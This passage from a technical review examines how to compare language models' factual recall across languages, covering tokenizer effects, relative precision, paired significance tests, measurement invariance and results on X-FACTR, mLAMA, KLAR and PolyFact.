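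The experiment doesn't rule out a tokenizer effect. Automatic conversion replaces an established Devanagari spelling with a Latin one that may not appear in the training text, and its unfamiliarity could cancel any gain from using fewer tokens. Two other models, Gemma and Llama, use far fewer tokens for Devanagari than Qwen does and still depended on the script, which supports the researchers' reading. But the task gives the model both names, whereas a factual probe makes it produce one.

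In Arabic, having fewer tokens can even be a disadvantage. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, had models pick out place names in Arabic text. The models did worst on names that were a single token, especially when the name was also an ordinary word. For example, one Arabic word is both a place name and an adjective meaning "proposed". If the tokenizer keeps it whole, the model starts from the same token in both senses. In English, a capital letter usually marks the difference, but Arabic has no capitals.

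Accuracy on one-token names was highest in models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies and fell in those with very large ones. ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic and has a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens, did worst. A large vocabulary of Arabic words, which Rust and colleagues' results seem to favour, therefore lowers accuracy on names. The names were in these models' input, so the effect on recall may be different. X-FACTR has no Arabic facts, and its finding that one-token answers are easier may not hold in Arabic, where many place names are also everyday words.

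## Comparing languages when raw scores are not comparable

Multilingual BERT scores 13.6% in English and 2.5% in Chinese on X-FACTR. This gap is not a reliable measure of the difference in the model's factual knowledge, because the scores come from different facts, in sentences of different quality, with answers that the tokenizer splits differently. Kassner and colleagues avoided such comparisons on mLAMA, and Semenov and Sennrich also warn against them on other highly multilingual datasets of facts, which were not designed for direct comparisons between languages.

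A simplified formula helps to show what a fair comparison would need:

P@1 ≈ *K* × *T*

*K* is the share of the tested facts that the model knows, and *T* is the share of those known facts that are scored as correct, given the wording, the tokenizer and the scoring rule. The formula ignores lucky guesses. *K* changes with the set of facts, even for the same model, and *T* changes with the language. Researchers have several ways to hold some of these factors constant, and the stronger methods control more of them.

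### Dividing by the English score

Relative precision divides a language's P@1 by multilingual BERT's English P@1 on the same facts. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model gets 70% of famous facts and 20% of obscure facts right in English. On both kinds of fact, it does half as well in language A as in English, and 80% as well in language B. Wikidata has names in A mostly for famous things, but it has names in B for many more things.

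| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous facts, as a share of those tested | 90% | 20% |
| Accuracy on famous facts | 35% | 56% |
| Accuracy on obscure facts | 10% | 16% |
| Raw P@1 | 32.5% | 24.0% |
| English P@1 on the same facts | 65.0% | 30.0% |
| Relative precision | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A has the higher raw score, although the model is better in B on both kinds of fact. Relative precision correctly gives 0.50 for A and 0.80 for B, because the easy facts raise the English score in the denominator as much as they raise A's score.

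This works perfectly only if the model loses the same proportion of famous and obscure facts. Suppose that in language C it keeps 90% of its English accuracy on famous facts but only 10% on obscure ones. C's relative precision would then be 0.88 with A's mix of facts and 0.47 with B's. Such a gap is realistic, since the few facts that carried over into Persian in Oji and colleagues' experiment mostly had subjects that were common in English text.

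Relative precision does not remove *T* either. Suppose a model knows 40% of a set of facts in both English and Turkish, but the English prompts elicit 90% of the facts it knows and the Turkish prompts only 60%. It would score 36% in English and 24% in Turkish, for a relative precision of 0.67, even though it knows the same amount in both languages. Dividing the Turkish score by the English one cancels the effect of the facts, which are the same in both, but not the effects of the sentences and tokens, which differ.

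Sometimes the English prompt is faulty. mLAMA's English template for religion is "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion", which fits answers like "Muslim" or "Christian", but nearly all the listed answers are nouns like "Islam" and "Christianity". On this relation, Keleg and Magdy found that multilingual BERT scored 1.5% in English, 30.1% in Korean, 35.1% in Georgian and 54.6% in Russian. Dividing the Russian score by the English one would give a relative precision of about 36.

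One relation with a poor English template has a limited effect on an average over mLAMA's 44 relations. If a better template had raised the English score on religion to 50%, the English average would have risen from 35.0% to about 36.1%. But relative precision would then have fallen by about 3% in every other language.

Relative precision also depends on the choice of denominator. Kassner and colleagues divide by multilingual BERT's own English score. The English-only BERT usually scores higher, so its relative precision is usually above 1. Dividing by the English-only model's 38.5% instead of multilingual BERT's 35.0% would lower every language's figure by about 9%. Relative precision can also rise because a model got worse in English, so it should appear next to the English score.

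Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, use a different reference point, which suits tests that cover different languages. They took 1,364 published scores for 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets and fitted a statistical model:

score = overall average + language effect + task effect + model effect + error

Leaving out the model effect gives the score a typical model would reach in that language on that task. Dividing a model's actual score by this typical score shows how well the model does for that language.

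The language effect can also be used alone to rank languages. Haitian Creole appears in only one of the 11 datasets, an easy one, so it ranked among the top ten languages by plain averages. After adjusting for task difficulty, it ranked 34th.

The language effect still combines the models' ability with translation quality and the effect of the tokenizer. The formula also assumes a hard task is equally hard in every language, though Hu and colleagues suggest adding a term for exceptions when more data are available.

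### The same facts in every language

Testing every language on the same facts, with a dataset such as BMLAMA or KLAR, is a stronger method than relative precision because it allows Korean and Swahili to be compared directly instead of through English. Using the same list of candidate answers also makes the chance of guessing correctly the same in every language.

The size of the gap still depends on which facts the set contains. In language C, the model would look almost as good as in English on a shared set of mostly famous facts, but much worse on a set of mostly obscure ones.

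A shared set doesn't guarantee equivalent wording across languages either, because translation errors like those in KLAR can affect only some languages. The corrected version of KLAR in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* deliberately includes disputed cases, such as places whose status is contested, and has a separate entry for each valid answer.

*PolyFact* shows how much checking a large set of facts shared across languages needs. It started with 100,113 facts that had names in all 12 languages, and a language model wrote the questions. A second model judged the items using web searches and agreed with human annotators 91% of the time. Other checks compared the answers with Wikidata and removed questions that gave away their answer. These steps left 58,807 facts and reduced the number of relations from 22 to 14. Only the 2,483 facts meant for evaluation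 were reviewed one by one in every language.

Qi and colleagues use their shared set, BMLAMA, to avoid comparing levels of knowledge at all. They measure whether a model ranks the candidate answers in the same order in two languages, with a score called RankC. For a question with *N* candidates:

P@*j* = number of candidates in the top *j* in both languages ÷ *j*

RankC = *w*₁ × P@1 + *w*₂ × P@2 + … + *w*ₙ × P@*N*

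Here P@1 means agreement on the top candidate, whether or not it is correct. The weights shrink by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) from each term to the next and add up to 1. With ten candidates, the first weight is 0.63, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09. If a model ranks Beijing first and Shanghai second in English, but the reverse in Greek, and ranks the other candidates in the same order in both languages, only the first term is zero and the score is 0.37.

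RankC doesn't depend on how many answers are right, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in both languages counts as consistent. Two random orderings of ten candidates would score about 16% on average, because some overlap is inevitable. The generative model BLOOM-3b averaged 25% across pairs of languages, about 9 points above chance.

### Comparing differences instead of levels

A tester can avoid much of the problem by comparing scores only within a language. Two models given the same Greek prompts are tested on the same facts, with the same wording and the same list of accepted answers. The tester then checks whether the difference between their scores is similar in other languages.

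Jiang and colleagues report scores that allow this comparison for multilingual BERT and several monolingual models. The models filled all the blanks at once to produce these scores.

| Language | Multilingual BERT | Single-language model | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.57% | 17.92% | +4.35 | 1.3 |
| French | 10.21% | 10.36% | +0.15 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 1.87% | 6.77% | +4.90 | 3.6 |
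| Chinese | 2.50% | 5.47% | +2.97 | 2.2 |
| Turkish | 2.00% | 3.36% | +1.36 | 1.7 |
| Greek | 4.49% | 3.00% | −1.49 | 0.7 |

The direction of each difference is fairly safe to compare across languages, but its size is harder to interpret. Switching to a single-language model raises the English and Russian scores by about the same number of points, but this increases the English score by a third and more than triples the Russian one. Both measures are valid, so a claim that a method "helps more" in one language should hold in both points and proportions.

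Comparing models also leaves one language-specific factor uncontrolled, because each single-language model has its own tokenizer. Semenov and Sennrich's design controls more factors, because they changed only the wording and kept the same model and tokenizer. However, it answers a narrower question. It can show that better sentences helped in Vietnamese and not in Spanish, but not whether Llama 2 has learned more facts in Spanish than in Vietnamese.

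### Answer length and guessing

With any of these designs, researchers can also score one-token and longer answers separately, so that a language doesn't look better just because more of its answers are short. Swapping the English and Chinese mixes of answer lengths measured this effect earlier. But the facts with one-token answers differ between languages, and separating them leaves small groups. X-FACTR has only 199 facts with one-token answers in Marathi, 67 in Punjabi and 53 in Bengali.

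Scores from multiple-choice tests also need a correction for guessing. Solving the earlier guessing formula for the share of facts that the model knows gives:

corrected score = (score − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*)

The table applies this to *PolyFact*, where chance is 25%. It shows the scores of the two models tested, before any extra training, in nine better-resourced languages and in the other three (Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili).

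| Model | Nine languages | Three languages | Ratio | Nine, corrected | Three, corrected | Ratio, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.7% | 37.5% | 0.80 | 28.9% | 16.7% | 0.58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.2% | 42.3% | 0.78 | 38.9% | 23.1% | 0.59 |

Before the correction, both models seem to keep about four-fifths of their accuracy in the three less-resourced languages, but after it they keep less than three-fifths. The correction also changes which model has the smaller gap, but the difference between the two gaps is too small to matter.

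This formula assumes that a model guesses evenly when it doesn't know the answer, but many models have a default answer. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) dealt with a similar problem when testing whether models could find ungrammatical sentences in 30 languages. Models tended to accept faulty sentences, so plain accuracy would depend on the share of sentences that were faulty. *M-GATE* therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for answers unrelated to the truth. The best model scored only 0.36.

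Their test covers grammar, but a comparable correction for factual probes can replace 1/*n* with the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. On mLAMA's religion questions, always answering Islam would score 53.7% in English. If that score is similar in Russian, the correction reduces multilingual BERT's 54.6% there to about 2%.

### Sampling error and paired tests

Even on a well-matched test, a score from a few hundred facts is uncertain, because another sample of facts would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is:

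standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Multilingual BERT scored 9.61% on 210 Chinese facts with one-token answers, so the standard error is √(0.0961 × 0.9039 ÷ 210), or about 2.0 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 5.6% to 13.6%. The corresponding English score, 22.40% on 18,903 facts, has a standard error of 0.3 points.

This simple interval is unreliable for small samples, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed with simulated tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when a model gets every question wrong, which suggests complete certainty. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For the Chinese score, the Wilson interval is 6.3% to 14.4%. For a model that missed all 53 of the Bengali one-token facts, it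 would be 0% to 6.8%.

The true uncertainty of a factual probe is usually even larger, because P@1 weights small and large relations equally. Facts in the same relation also share a template, so one mistranslation can make them all fail. Miller handles such groups with clustered standard errors, which grow when the answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together.

Translations of the same question also form a group, so their results are not independent. The version of MGSM that Miller analysed has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for the overall score. Grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62 points, about what 700 independent questions would have given. Adding languages therefore provides much less evidence about a model's overall score than adding the same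 number of independent questions would.

When a test covers the same facts in two languages, comparing the scores fact by fact can give a more precise result. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, and the same arithmetic works for one model in two languages. The tester takes the difference in score on each fact (1, 0 or −1) and computes the standard error of those differences. If mostly the same facts are easy in both languages, the differences vary less than the scores do.

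Suppose a model is tested on the same 1,000 facts in Spanish and Portuguese. It gets 300 right in Spanish and 270 in Portuguese, including 240 that it gets right in both. It therefore gets 60 right only in Spanish and 30 only in Portuguese.

| Method | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate scores | 3.0 points | 2.0 points | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| Paired, fact by fact | 3.0 points | 0.9 points | 1.1 to 4.9 |

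Only the paired analysis shows that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When many languages are compared, some gaps will still pass the significance test by luck. KLAR's 17 languages form 136 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about seven pairs would appear to differ even if none did, so the tester has to correct for the number of comparisons.

Neither analysis accounts for wording. A paired test can show that a gap would persist with other facts of the same kind, but a gap caused by a faulty template would persist too. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, suggests measuring how much scores change within a single language. That study measures social bias rather than factual knowledge, scoring how strongly a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 0.5 meaning no preference.

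Kumar had ten models score 362 English items, machine translations of them in seven languages, and English rewordings. Most of the rewordings came from translating the English into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. The typical shift from rewording alone was 0.008, which is the noise floor for the gaps between languages. The average drop from English was 0.007 in Spanish, which is no more than the noise floor, and 0.030 in Hindi.

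To test each drop, Kumar paired every translated item with its English original. If the language made no difference, an item's score would be as likely to rise as to fall. Kumar therefore flipped the signs of the changes at random 20,000 times and counted how often the average change was as large as the real one. Scores fell in all 70 combinations of model and language, but only 28 of the drops passed this test after a correction for the number of comparisons. None of the 30 comparisons between English and reworded English passed.

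Kumar estimates that detecting a real gap of 0.02 80% of the time would take about 850 items per language. Right-or-wrong answers often vary more than the scores in that estimate. With the Spanish and Portuguese figures above, detecting a two-point gap equally reliably would take about 1,750 facts. BMLAMA's 53-language version has 3,070 facts, enough to compare overall scores but not single relations, which have about 100 each.

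### Whether two versions measure the same thing

Psychologists met this problem long before language models existed, when they translated intelligence and personality tests. Their name for what a fair comparison requires is measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the definition that Meredith published in 1993:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

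*X* is the observed score, *ξ* is the ability the test should measure, *g* is the group, and *F* is the distribution of scores. The equation means that people of equal ability have the same chance of getting each score, whatever their group. For a factual probe, the groups are the language versions, and equal knowledge should lead to equal scores in each.

A weaker form of invariance explains why comparing differences is safer than comparing levels. In a common model, the score on an item is:

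score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

Under metric invariance, the loadings are the same in both languages but the intercepts may differ. An item can then be harder in Tamil for reasons unrelated to knowledge, but the same increase in knowledge raises the score by the same amount in both languages. That would justify comparing the gap between two models in Tamil with their gap in English, but not the Tamil score with the English one.

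Researchers can test this item by item. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran about 100 models on MGSM in 11 languages, including English, and on Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in seven. Others had translated both benchmarks from English.

For each language, they estimated the difficulty of every item with the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the language model's ability minus the item's difficulty. They then checked whether the same items were hard in every language.

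On MGSM, the agreement between the 11 rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.54. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated rankings of 11 languages would give about 0.09. Translation therefore preserves some of the items' relative difficulty, but far from all of it. The standard deviation of an item's rank across languages averaged 48 places out of 250.

Difficulty rankings agreed more closely between pairs of Indo-European languages. The correlation was 0.72 for German and Russian and 0.67 for English and Spanish, but 0.29 for French and Swahili and 0.19 for French and Telugu. German and Russian had one of the strongest correlations despite their different scripts. The overall agreement did not fall when Dhar and colleagues removed the closely agreeing Indo-European languages, so it doesn't come only from similarities among those languages.

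They then looked for the items responsible. For each language, they used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty as a reference, and tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English relative to that reference. Psychologists call such a shift differential item functioning. On MGSM, 48% of the tested items shifted significantly, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages, with the highest rates in Swahili and Telugu. On Global MMLU, the average was 32%, and Swahili's rate was 69%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

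Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from specific items more than from whole languages, and that better translations or removing bad items could reduce it. But their method can't rule out an effect on a whole language. If a tokenizer made every Swahili item harder by the same amount, the stable items used for comparison would become harder too, and the method would miss the change.

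One benchmark consists of mathematics problems and the other of multiple-choice questions, whereas a factual cloze probe has the model fill in a name. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Difficulty was more stable for Global MMLU's science and medical questions (an average *W* of 0.65) than for its other subjects (0.56), so it may be less stable for facts about people and places, whose difficulty depends more on how well each language's texts cover them.

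Similar average difficulty also does not show that two versions measure the same thing. In Kumar's study, items' scores in English correlated at 0.48 with their scores after rewording but only 0.23 with their scores in translation. The average score could change by a few hundredths while different items became the high and low scorers. Similarly, a probed model could have nearly equal P@1 in two languages on the same facts but get largely different facts right in each.

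## What the results show for Indo-European and other languages

In most tests, models recall facts best on average in Indo-European languages, but many individual languages don't fit this pattern. Languages with high scores also tend to share an alphabet and have a lot of training text.

### Masked models

The table shows multilingual BERT's accuracy on X-FACTR in 15 of the 23 languages, with the model filling all the blanks at once. Each language has its own set of facts, so small differences between rows mean little.

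| Language | Family | Script | Facts | P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | Latin | 45,684 | 13.57% |
| French | Indo-European | Latin | 40,240 | 10.21% |
| Greek | Indo-European | Greek | 13,034 | 4.49% |
| Russian | Indo-European | Cyrillic | 26,265 | 1.87% |
| Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | Latin | 13,642 | 8.34% |
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | Latin | 6,834 | 6.24% |
| Tagalog | Austronesian | Latin | 7,116 | 5.41% |
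| Cebuano | Austronesian | Latin | 8,160 | 3.93% |
| Malagasy | Austronesian | Latin | 4,945 | 3.36% |
| Hungarian | Uralic | Latin | 20,438 | 2.54% |
| Waray | Austronesian | Latin | 7,342 | 2.29% |
| Turkish | Turkic | Latin | 16,104 | 2.00% |
| Korean | Koreanic | Hangul | 16,098 | 4.08% |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | Chinese | 23,142 | 2.50% |
| Japanese | Japonic | Japanese | 25,144 | 0.85% |

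English and French have the highest scores, but Vietnamese, Swahili and Tagalog all score above Greek and Russian. The Latin alphabet doesn't guarantee a good score either. Hungarian and Turkish use it and have more facts in the dataset than Vietnamese does, yet score about 2%.

Across these 15 languages, the number of facts, a rough sign of how much people have written in a language, has almost no rank correlation with the scores (−0.06). The share of one-token answers, which depends on how the tokenizer splits names, has a stronger correlation (0.50), though this is just below the roughly 0.52 needed for statistical significance with 15 languages.

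The ranking of languages also changes with the model. Jiang and colleagues ran the same test on XLM-R, a model trained on web pages instead of Wikipedia. It scored 8.52% in Vietnamese and 8.19% in English, and did better in Russian (5.26%) and Korean (5.11%) than in French (4.70%) or Dutch (4.42%). The gap between English and Russian was smaller than for multilingual BERT, partly because XLM-R scored higher in Russian and partly because it scored 5 points lower in English.

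XLM, a third masked model, was trained on Wikipedia, as multilingual BERT was. It scored 5.77% in Japanese, compared with multilingual BERT's 0.85%, and only 2.29% in Russian. Japanese was multilingual BERT's lowest-scoring language, but XLM scored higher in it than in Russian, Turkish or Hungarian.

Kassner and colleagues tested multilingual BERT on mLAMA using relative precision, which compares each language with English on the same facts. They judged its performance reasonable in 21 of the 53 languages. In the other 32, it scored below 60% of its English result. Relative precision ranged from about 0.2 to almost 1, and they gave Japanese and Thai as examples of languages clearly behind English.

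The results aren't grouped by language family, but the list of languages shows that at least 14 of the 32 weak languages are Indo-European. The list contains 35 Indo-European languages and 18 others, so the others can account for at most 18 of the 32.

Kassner and colleagues also plotted each language's P@1 against the number of articles in its Wikipedia and found no clear trend. The article counts date from January 2021, after the model was trained, so they only approximate the number of articles it was trained on.

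A multilingual model recalls different facts even in closely related languages. In X-FACTR, English and Dutch had the largest overlap in correct answers of any language pair, at only 34%. Multilingual BERT gave the correct answer in only one language for half of the facts it recalled. For example, it correctly completed "Tencent QQ is developed by ____" in Chinese but answered "QQ" in English.

Some of this disagreement comes from default answers that differ by language. When Kassner and colleagues asked where things were created, the model's most common answer was Germany in German, the Netherlands in Dutch and Italy in Italian. They then took the answer given in the most languages for each fact, which was right 41.1% of the time, compared with 35.0% for English alone. The English score therefore understates what the model has stored, even though English is its strongest language on most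 tests.

### Generative models on the same facts

The table shows results for two generative models, each with seven billion parameters, on the 2,039 test facts in *PolyFact*, which are the same in every language. OLMo-2 learned mostly from English text, and Qwen-2.5 from a more multilingual mixture. Guessing scores 25%. Always picking the option that is most often correct for other questions scores 29%.

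| Language | Family | Script | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | Latin | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| French | Indo-European | Latin | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| German | Indo-European | Latin | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| Portuguese | Indo-European | Latin | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Spanish | Indo-European | Latin | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| Russian | Indo-European | Cyrillic | 36.7% | 48.5% |
| Bengali | Indo-European | Bengali | 26.1% | 33.1% |
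| Indonesian | Austronesian | Latin | 52.1% | 59.2% |
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | Latin | 34.1% | 34.7% |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | Chinese | 28.0% | 48.6% |
| Japanese | Japonic | Japanese | 28.0% | 44.9% |
| Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | Arabic | 25.7% | 39.6% |

Bengali ranks last in Qwen-2.5 and second to last in OLMo-2, even though it is Indo-European. Indonesian, which is not Indo-European, scores within five points of French, German, Portuguese and Spanish in OLMo-2 and higher than Portuguese and Spanish in Qwen-2.5.

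OLMo-2 scores below 29% in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Bengali, so there is no sign that it can use its stored facts in those languages. Qwen-2.5 scores 21 points higher than OLMo-2 in Chinese, 17 in Japanese and 14 in Arabic, but 7 lower in English and about the same in Swahili. After correction for guessing, Qwen-2.5 scores about 58% in English, 46% in Indonesian, 31% in Russian and Chinese, 13% in Swahili and 11% in Bengali.

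The questions may be less reliable in some languages than in others. Among the translated names that the researchers considered risky, 3.6% were wrong overall, compared with 6.9% in Swahili. They removed the wrong names, but language models did most of the checking, and people reviewed samples.

OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 also wrote answers to KLAR's questions in 17 languages. OLMo-2 got 62.9% right in English, 40.4% in French, 24.4% in Dutch, 22.5% in Spanish, and no more than about 20% in any other language. It did about as well in Turkish (14.9%) and Hebrew (14.3%) as in Catalan (14.1%), and better than in Ukrainian (10.3%). Qwen-2.5 got 54.0% right in Turkish, about the same as in Russian (53.3%) and well above Ukrainian (43.5%) and Catalan (43.0%).

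OLMo-2 scored 2.9% in Persian, its lowest score in any language tested, and Qwen-2.5 scored only 6.7%. These scores may be low partly because nobody reviewed KLAR's Persian templates by hand. Scores on KLAR also vary a lot between research teams. In Japanese, OLMo-2 scored 8.1%, while Llama-2-7B, an older model of the same size, scored 63.1% in the evaluation by KLAR's creators. A difference that large probably comes from how the teams ran and scored the test as well as from the models.

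*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* avoids this problem by testing nine models the same way on 1,742 KLAR facts in English and four non-Indo-European languages. The table shows results for the smallest and largest model in each model family, averaged over the nine relations.

| Model | English | Arabic | Japanese | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
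| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.6% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 44.2% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 71.3% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 78.7% | 41.0% | 33.6% | 42.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.6% | 65.1% | 57.0% | 67.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 78.4% | 46.1% | 38.5% | 43.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 76.5% | 69.8% |

On average, the small models score about 35 points higher in English than in the other languages. The gap falls to 18 points in Qwen3 8B, 13 in Llama 3.1 8B and 10 in Gemma 3 12B. Chinese is the best of the four other languages in both Qwen models but the worst in both Llama models and in Gemma 3 12B.

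English may also have reached a ceiling on this test. On questions about official languages, which make up a third of the facts, Llama's English score rose only from 66.3% to 67.8% between the one-billion and eight-billion-parameter versions. The questions it still gets wrong may have several acceptable answers when the test accepts only one. If the English score can hardly rise, the gap with other languages will shrink as models grow, even if the models keep learning more facts in English.

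The gap between English and the other languages also depends on the kind of fact. For official languages, Gemma 3 12B scored 66.3% in English and between 60.5% and 62.1% in the other four languages. For capitals, it scored 92.6% in English and between 64.9% and 75.3% in the others. For manufacturers, it scored higher in Arabic (88.6%), Japanese and Korean (both 85.7%) than in English (71.4%), though there were only 35 of these facts. An average over relations therefore depends partly on how many have cities as answers, since the model has to produce a city's name in the right script.

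The study's main question was whether models still recall a fact when the question mentions its subject indirectly. Instead of asking for a country's capital, the researchers wrote that a person with an invented name arrives in the country and heads for its political capital, then asked which city the person goes to. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered scores by 0.1 points in English and by 1.2 to 3.6 points in the other languages. In Gemma 3 12B, the drop was between 0.6 and 2.0 points across all five languages, with no special penalty outside English. Direct questions may therefore make some models look slightly better outside English than they would be in ordinary use.

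### Facts tied to a country

A model may do well in a language only on facts about the country where people speak it. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*. They asked 14 models questions such as "In which country is Mumbai located?", with roughly 800 questions in each of 13 languages. Every correct answer was one of 13 countries, each paired with one of the languages. The table shows error rates averaged over the models, with the languages grouped by how much training text exists for them.

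| Training text | Languages | Errors, language's own country | Errors, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much | English, French, Chinese, Japanese | 3.8% | 29.8% |
| Medium | Hindi, Russian, Greek, Arabic | 26.7% | 50.5% |
| Little | Nepali, Ukrainian, Turkish, Swahili, Thai | 29.5% | 53.9% |

Half of the languages in the top group are Indo-European, compared with three of the four in the middle group, which has far more errors. This suggests that the amount of text matters more than language family. But error rates also differ within each group. Aggarwal and colleagues report that most models had error rates below 15% in English and French. If those two languages averaged 15% on questions about other countries, Chinese and Japanese would have to average about 45%, close to the middle group's 50.5%.

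Every model had a lower error rate on questions asked in the language of the country they were about. Llama-3-70B, the best model, got 2.4% of those questions wrong and 9.8% of the rest. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 34.7% and 66.0%. Default answers, such as "Saudi Arabia" for questions in Arabic, could explain part of this pattern.

Swahili and Turkish did better than the other languages with little text, at about the level of the middle group. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to the Latin alphabet, which lets a model reuse names it has learned in English. They did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that Swahili and Turkish lost their advantage when the model could answer from a short passage in the prompt instead of recalling facts.

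They also noticed similar errors in Hindi and Nepali, and in Russian and Ukrainian, and attributed this to a shared script. The languages in each pair are also closely related, so the similarity could equally come from their shared ancestry.

One example shows how a script can keep a model from recognising a name. Asked in English where Dijon is, Llama-3-70B answered France. Asked in Hindi, it mistook the Devanagari spelling of Dijon for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil. Hindi is Indo-European, but that did not help the model recognise the French name in Devanagari.

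### Agreement between languages in larger models

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* measures whether Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick give the same answers in English, German, Swedish, Spanish, Bulgarian and Korean, not whether those answers are right. Manev, the study's author, asked each question 20 times in each language, half of them with a setting that makes the answers more varied. A language model translated the answers into English, and Manev compared how often each answer occurred in each language.

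The measure, Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if a model gives the same answers equally often in both languages and grows as the answers diverge. Averaged over the models, it was lowest for Spanish and Swedish (0.126) and highest for Bulgarian and Korean (0.282).

Korean is the only non-Indo-European language in the test, and the pair with the most disagreement is Bulgarian and Korean. But those two languages also have different scripts, while Spanish and Swedish share one. The type of fact mattered more than the languages. The distance was 0.125 for capitals and 0.405 for occupations, where several answers can be correct. The dataset deliberately includes disputed facts, so disagreement is probably lower on ordinary ones.

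### Whether the gap has narrowed

The gap to English for Korean, Japanese, Chinese and Arabic is much smaller in recent models than in the early multilingual ones. On X-FACTR, multilingual BERT reached 30% of its English score in Korean, 18% in Chinese and 6% in Japanese. On KLAR, Gemma 3 12B reached 91% of its English score in Korean, 89% in Japanese, 88% in Arabic and 83% in Chinese.

Not all of this change is progress, because KLAR gives every language the same facts and its questions are easier to answer in verb-final languages than X-FACTR's sentences. The strongest evidence of progress is the comparison of small and large models on KLAR, where the facts and the scoring stay the same. Even there, some of the change is due to the ceiling on English scores.

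These comparisons are only with English, but *PolyFact* also allows a comparison between Indo-European and non-Indo-European languages. OLMo-2 averages 48.3% in the six Indo-European languages other than English and 33.6% in the five non-Indo-European ones, a gap of 14.7 points. Qwen-2.5 averages 53.2% and 45.4%, a gap of 7.8 points, and in that model Chinese catches up with Russian and Indonesian with Spanish.

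The gap remains wide for Swahili and Bengali. After correction for guessing, Qwen-2.5 gets less than a quarter as many facts right in either language as in English. None of these studies reports accuracy by language for the largest commercial models, so they cannot show whether those models still have the gap.

### Family, script, text and tokenizer

The table groups the languages by both family and script to separate the effects of the two. Within each group, it averages the scores from *PolyFact* and from the same researchers' KLAR test, leaving out English.

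| Model and test | Indo-European, Latin script | Indo-European, other scripts | Other families, Latin script | Other families, other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, *PolyFact* | 56.7% | 31.4% | 43.1% | 27.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, *PolyFact* | 59.5% | 40.8% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| OLMo-2, KLAR | 25.4% | 13.2% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

Among languages written in the Latin script, Indo-European languages lead the others by about 13 points in every row. Among languages in other scripts, they lead by 4 points in the first row and 3 in the last, but trail by 4 in the middle row. If language family explained the advantage, it should not depend so heavily on script.

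Even the 13-point Indo-European lead is doubtful, because Swahili accounts for most of it. The only other Latin-script language from outside the family in the *PolyFact* rows is Indonesian, and with Indonesian alone the lead falls to 4.6 points in OLMo-2 and 0.3 in Qwen-2.5. These groups contain two to five languages each, so a single language can change the result.

Swahili and Indonesian use the same alphabet, but Qwen-2.5 scores 24 points lower in Swahili, so script cannot be the whole explanation either. The most likely reason is that the model was trained on much less Swahili text, though confirming this would require its developers' data. OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 also score differently in Chinese on identical facts and questions, which suggests that training text matters. But the two models also have different tokenizers, so training text may not account for the whole difference.

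A small experiment in *PolyFact* continued OLMo-2's training on translated talks and other parallel texts, using the same tokenizer. The added text included about 4 million tokens of Swahili and 35 million of Bengali. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test rose by 3.5 points in Swahili and fell by 0.7 in Bengali. More text therefore did not reliably improve recall, although the texts were not chosen to teach the tested facts.

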